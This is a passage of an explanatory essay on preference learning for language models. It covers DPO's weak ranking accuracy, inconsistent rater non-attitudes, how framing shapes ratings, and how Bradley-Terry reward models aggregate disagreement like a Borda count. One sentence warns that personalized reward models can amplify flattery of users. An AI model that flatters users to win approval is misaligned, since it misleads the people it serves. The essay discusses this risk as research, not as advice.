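Preference training does not reliably make a model more likely to write the chosen answer in a pair than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most leading preference-trained models gave the chosen answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of the pairs in common datasets. They attribute this to the DPO objective, which is poor at correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model.

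This happens because the loss can fall without the model's ranking of the two answers changing. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, so it is about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected answer. To reverse this ranking, training has to raise the chosen answer's log-ratio more than 10 above the rejected answer's. With $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 5 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.47, but the rejected answer is still about 150 times as likely.

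Minimizing the loss may not require reversing the order. If 60% of raters prefer the chosen answer, the loss for this pair is lowest when the difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1$, or about 4. A perfectly trained model would still rank the rejected answer above the chosen one. Chen and colleagues calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect optimization would produce, and existing models fell well short of that too.

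A model can learn from preference data and still have low ranking accuracy. A long answer usually has a lower total probability than a short one because it contains more tokens, and a model may never write either answer in the pair. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy was closely related to win rates only while the model remained near its reference. A model's implicit reward, which depends on how much each answer's probability has changed, can also predict preferences well even when the model ranks answers badly by probability.

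### Ratings without an opinion behind them

All of these methods treat a rater's choice as evidence of a preference. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. He called such answers non-attitudes.

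Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same problem in two AI datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, someone gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Among ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

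The team distinguishes several causes. A rater may have no opinion, or may form one on the spot from whatever seems important. For example, one person gave a rating of 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Raters can also be consistent but interpret the question differently from one another. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

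Of 44 cases in which people gave clearly different ratings to an identical conversation, the team classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. The team selected only inconsistent ratings and used its own judgment to classify them, so these counts don't estimate how common each problem is.

Random answers alone would do limited damage. If 20% of raters choose at random and 75% of the others prefer answer A, A still wins 70% of the votes. The reward model would learn a smaller gap between the answers but still rank them correctly. More worryingly, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency was related to the ratings themselves. The less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent ones. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

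This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters were right. A person who gives nearly every prompt a high score will look consistent without thinking carefully about any of them. Removing raters at random would also change the result of some close votes. According to the paper's abstract, filtering shifts the average rating by over 13 points, but if the two groups are the same size, removing one moves the overall average by only about half the difference between the groups' averages.

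Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it also remains unknown whether filtering produces a better reward model. They add that many judgments probably do reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. Their evidence is most relevant to safety and other questions of value, where developers can't easily screen out unreliable raters in advance because neither demographics nor political views predicted who would be inconsistent.

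### How the question changes the preference

People with a stable goal can still express different preferences depending on what the developer asks. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and earned 50 for reaching its destination.

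Suppose one clip shows a vehicle collecting coins while driving away from its destination, and another shows it heading straight there without collecting any. The vehicle earns more points in the first clip but makes better decisions in the second. Someone who understands the scoring perfectly could prefer either one. The usual RLHF formula assumes that people add up the points in each clip, while an alternative assumes that they judge how far each decision fell short of the best one.

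Researchers tried to make people's choices match a particular formula without changing the points. Showing people the relevant totals and training them to judge the clips in a certain way both worked well. Changing just the question had a significant effect only for some formulas and settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, those trained on one of the formulas no longer followed it, possibly because they were tired.

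Most chatbot comparisons cover a single answer, so this ambiguity rarely arises. It matters more for agents, where a rater might reward either an agent's progress or the soundness of its decisions. In related experiments that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite, people sometimes overrode their own judgments when they believed their answers would train an AI system. Some preference data may therefore reflect what raters think a model should learn rather than which answer they prefer.

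### What a single score does with disagreement

Even if every rater has clear and stable preferences, a reward model must combine them into one score per answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that ordinary preference learning does this, in effect, by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores an answer by how often people prefer it to each alternative.

Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, the results are:

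| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda total | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 | 1.52 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 | 0 |

A majority prefers A to B, and also A to C, but B gets the highest score. To see why, let $w_{ij}$ be the share of people who prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives, for every answer $i$,

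$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}.$$

The right-hand side is the answer's Borda total, and the left-hand side is the total that the fitted scores predict. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the answers by their Borda totals. In this example, the fitted model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

Choosing B may be reasonable, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of people rank A last. But the developer never decided to favor compromise over the majority's choice, and the result depends on which answers the dataset includes. Without C, which nobody ranks first, the reward model would score A above B by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20.

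Preference datasets rarely contain every comparison for a prompt, so a reward model has to generalize from different people's judgments of different answers, both for a single prompt and across the whole dataset. If Arena's voters like jokes and Anthropic's raters dislike them, the learned score for jokes will depend partly on how many comparisons came from each group.

### Which findings conflict

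Findings that preference data teaches style appear to conflict with findings that it teaches skill, mostly because the studies used different data. Movva and colleagues removed questions with right answers, while Geng and colleagues measured much of their improvement on such questions. The same DPO process can teach a model to use bold headings or to do better mathematics, depending on how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. A model can also have low ranking accuracy and still improve its test scores, because ranking accuracy depends on the probabilities it assigns to particular texts, while test scores measure the quality of its new answers.

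The feature studies and the research on non-attitudes are also compatible, because a few features can predict choices fairly well across thousands of votes even if many of those votes would change on another day.

Different datasets record opposite preferences about refusals, jokes and informality, so no single reward model can fit them all without knowing the context. The delta learning results contradict the common assumption that good preference data needs excellent chosen answers, at least for models with about 8 billion parameters. Researchers disagree about whether more labels will cancel out raters' inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues' results suggest that they won't when inconsistent raters lean in the same direction, but settling the question would require training reward models on filtered and unfiltered labels and comparing the resulting policies.

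### Better ways to use disagreement

If people have stable but different tastes, a developer can personalize the reward. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs to bullet points, although raters as a whole strongly favored bullet points. Learning each person's taste on this feature from 16 conversations improved a standard measure of prediction by 1.1%. The gain is small, but the method lets a developer personalize formatting without also training the model to repeat a user's political views.

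Personalization doesn't help when a rater has no stable preference to learn. It can also make flattery worse if the reward model adapts to everything a user approves of, which is a good reason to limit personalization to chosen features.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In the example with three answers, suppose each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last. A averages 1.10 with a standard deviation of about 1.0, and B averages 1.45 with a standard deviation of about 0.5. A's larger spread means that people disagree much more about A than about B. A developer could then avoid divisive answers, or have the assistant ask what the user wants. But the developer can't measure this spread from anonymous votes on a single pair, and also needs to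 collect several judgments from each person.

Better ways of asking raters for their preferences can improve the labels. The easiest step is to repeat a small share of the comparisons, some with the answers in reverse order and some with slightly different wording. This shows how much of the data depends on chance or presentation. Another approach is to break long answers into parts that are easier to compare. *DxHF* (2025) found in a simulation that this generally made feedback more accurate, whether the simulated raters were careful or nearly random. The simulation used only 50 pairs from Anthropic's data, so it is weak evidence about real raters.

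Developers can also turn the preferences into written principles and decide which ones to keep. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) uses a language model to compress a preference dataset into a short list of rules, the reverse of Anthropic's use of written principles to label data. Such a list can expose a bias toward certain answers or describe what a particular group wants, but it can also miss important preferences. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, which found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers over refusals, which the list of rules had left out.
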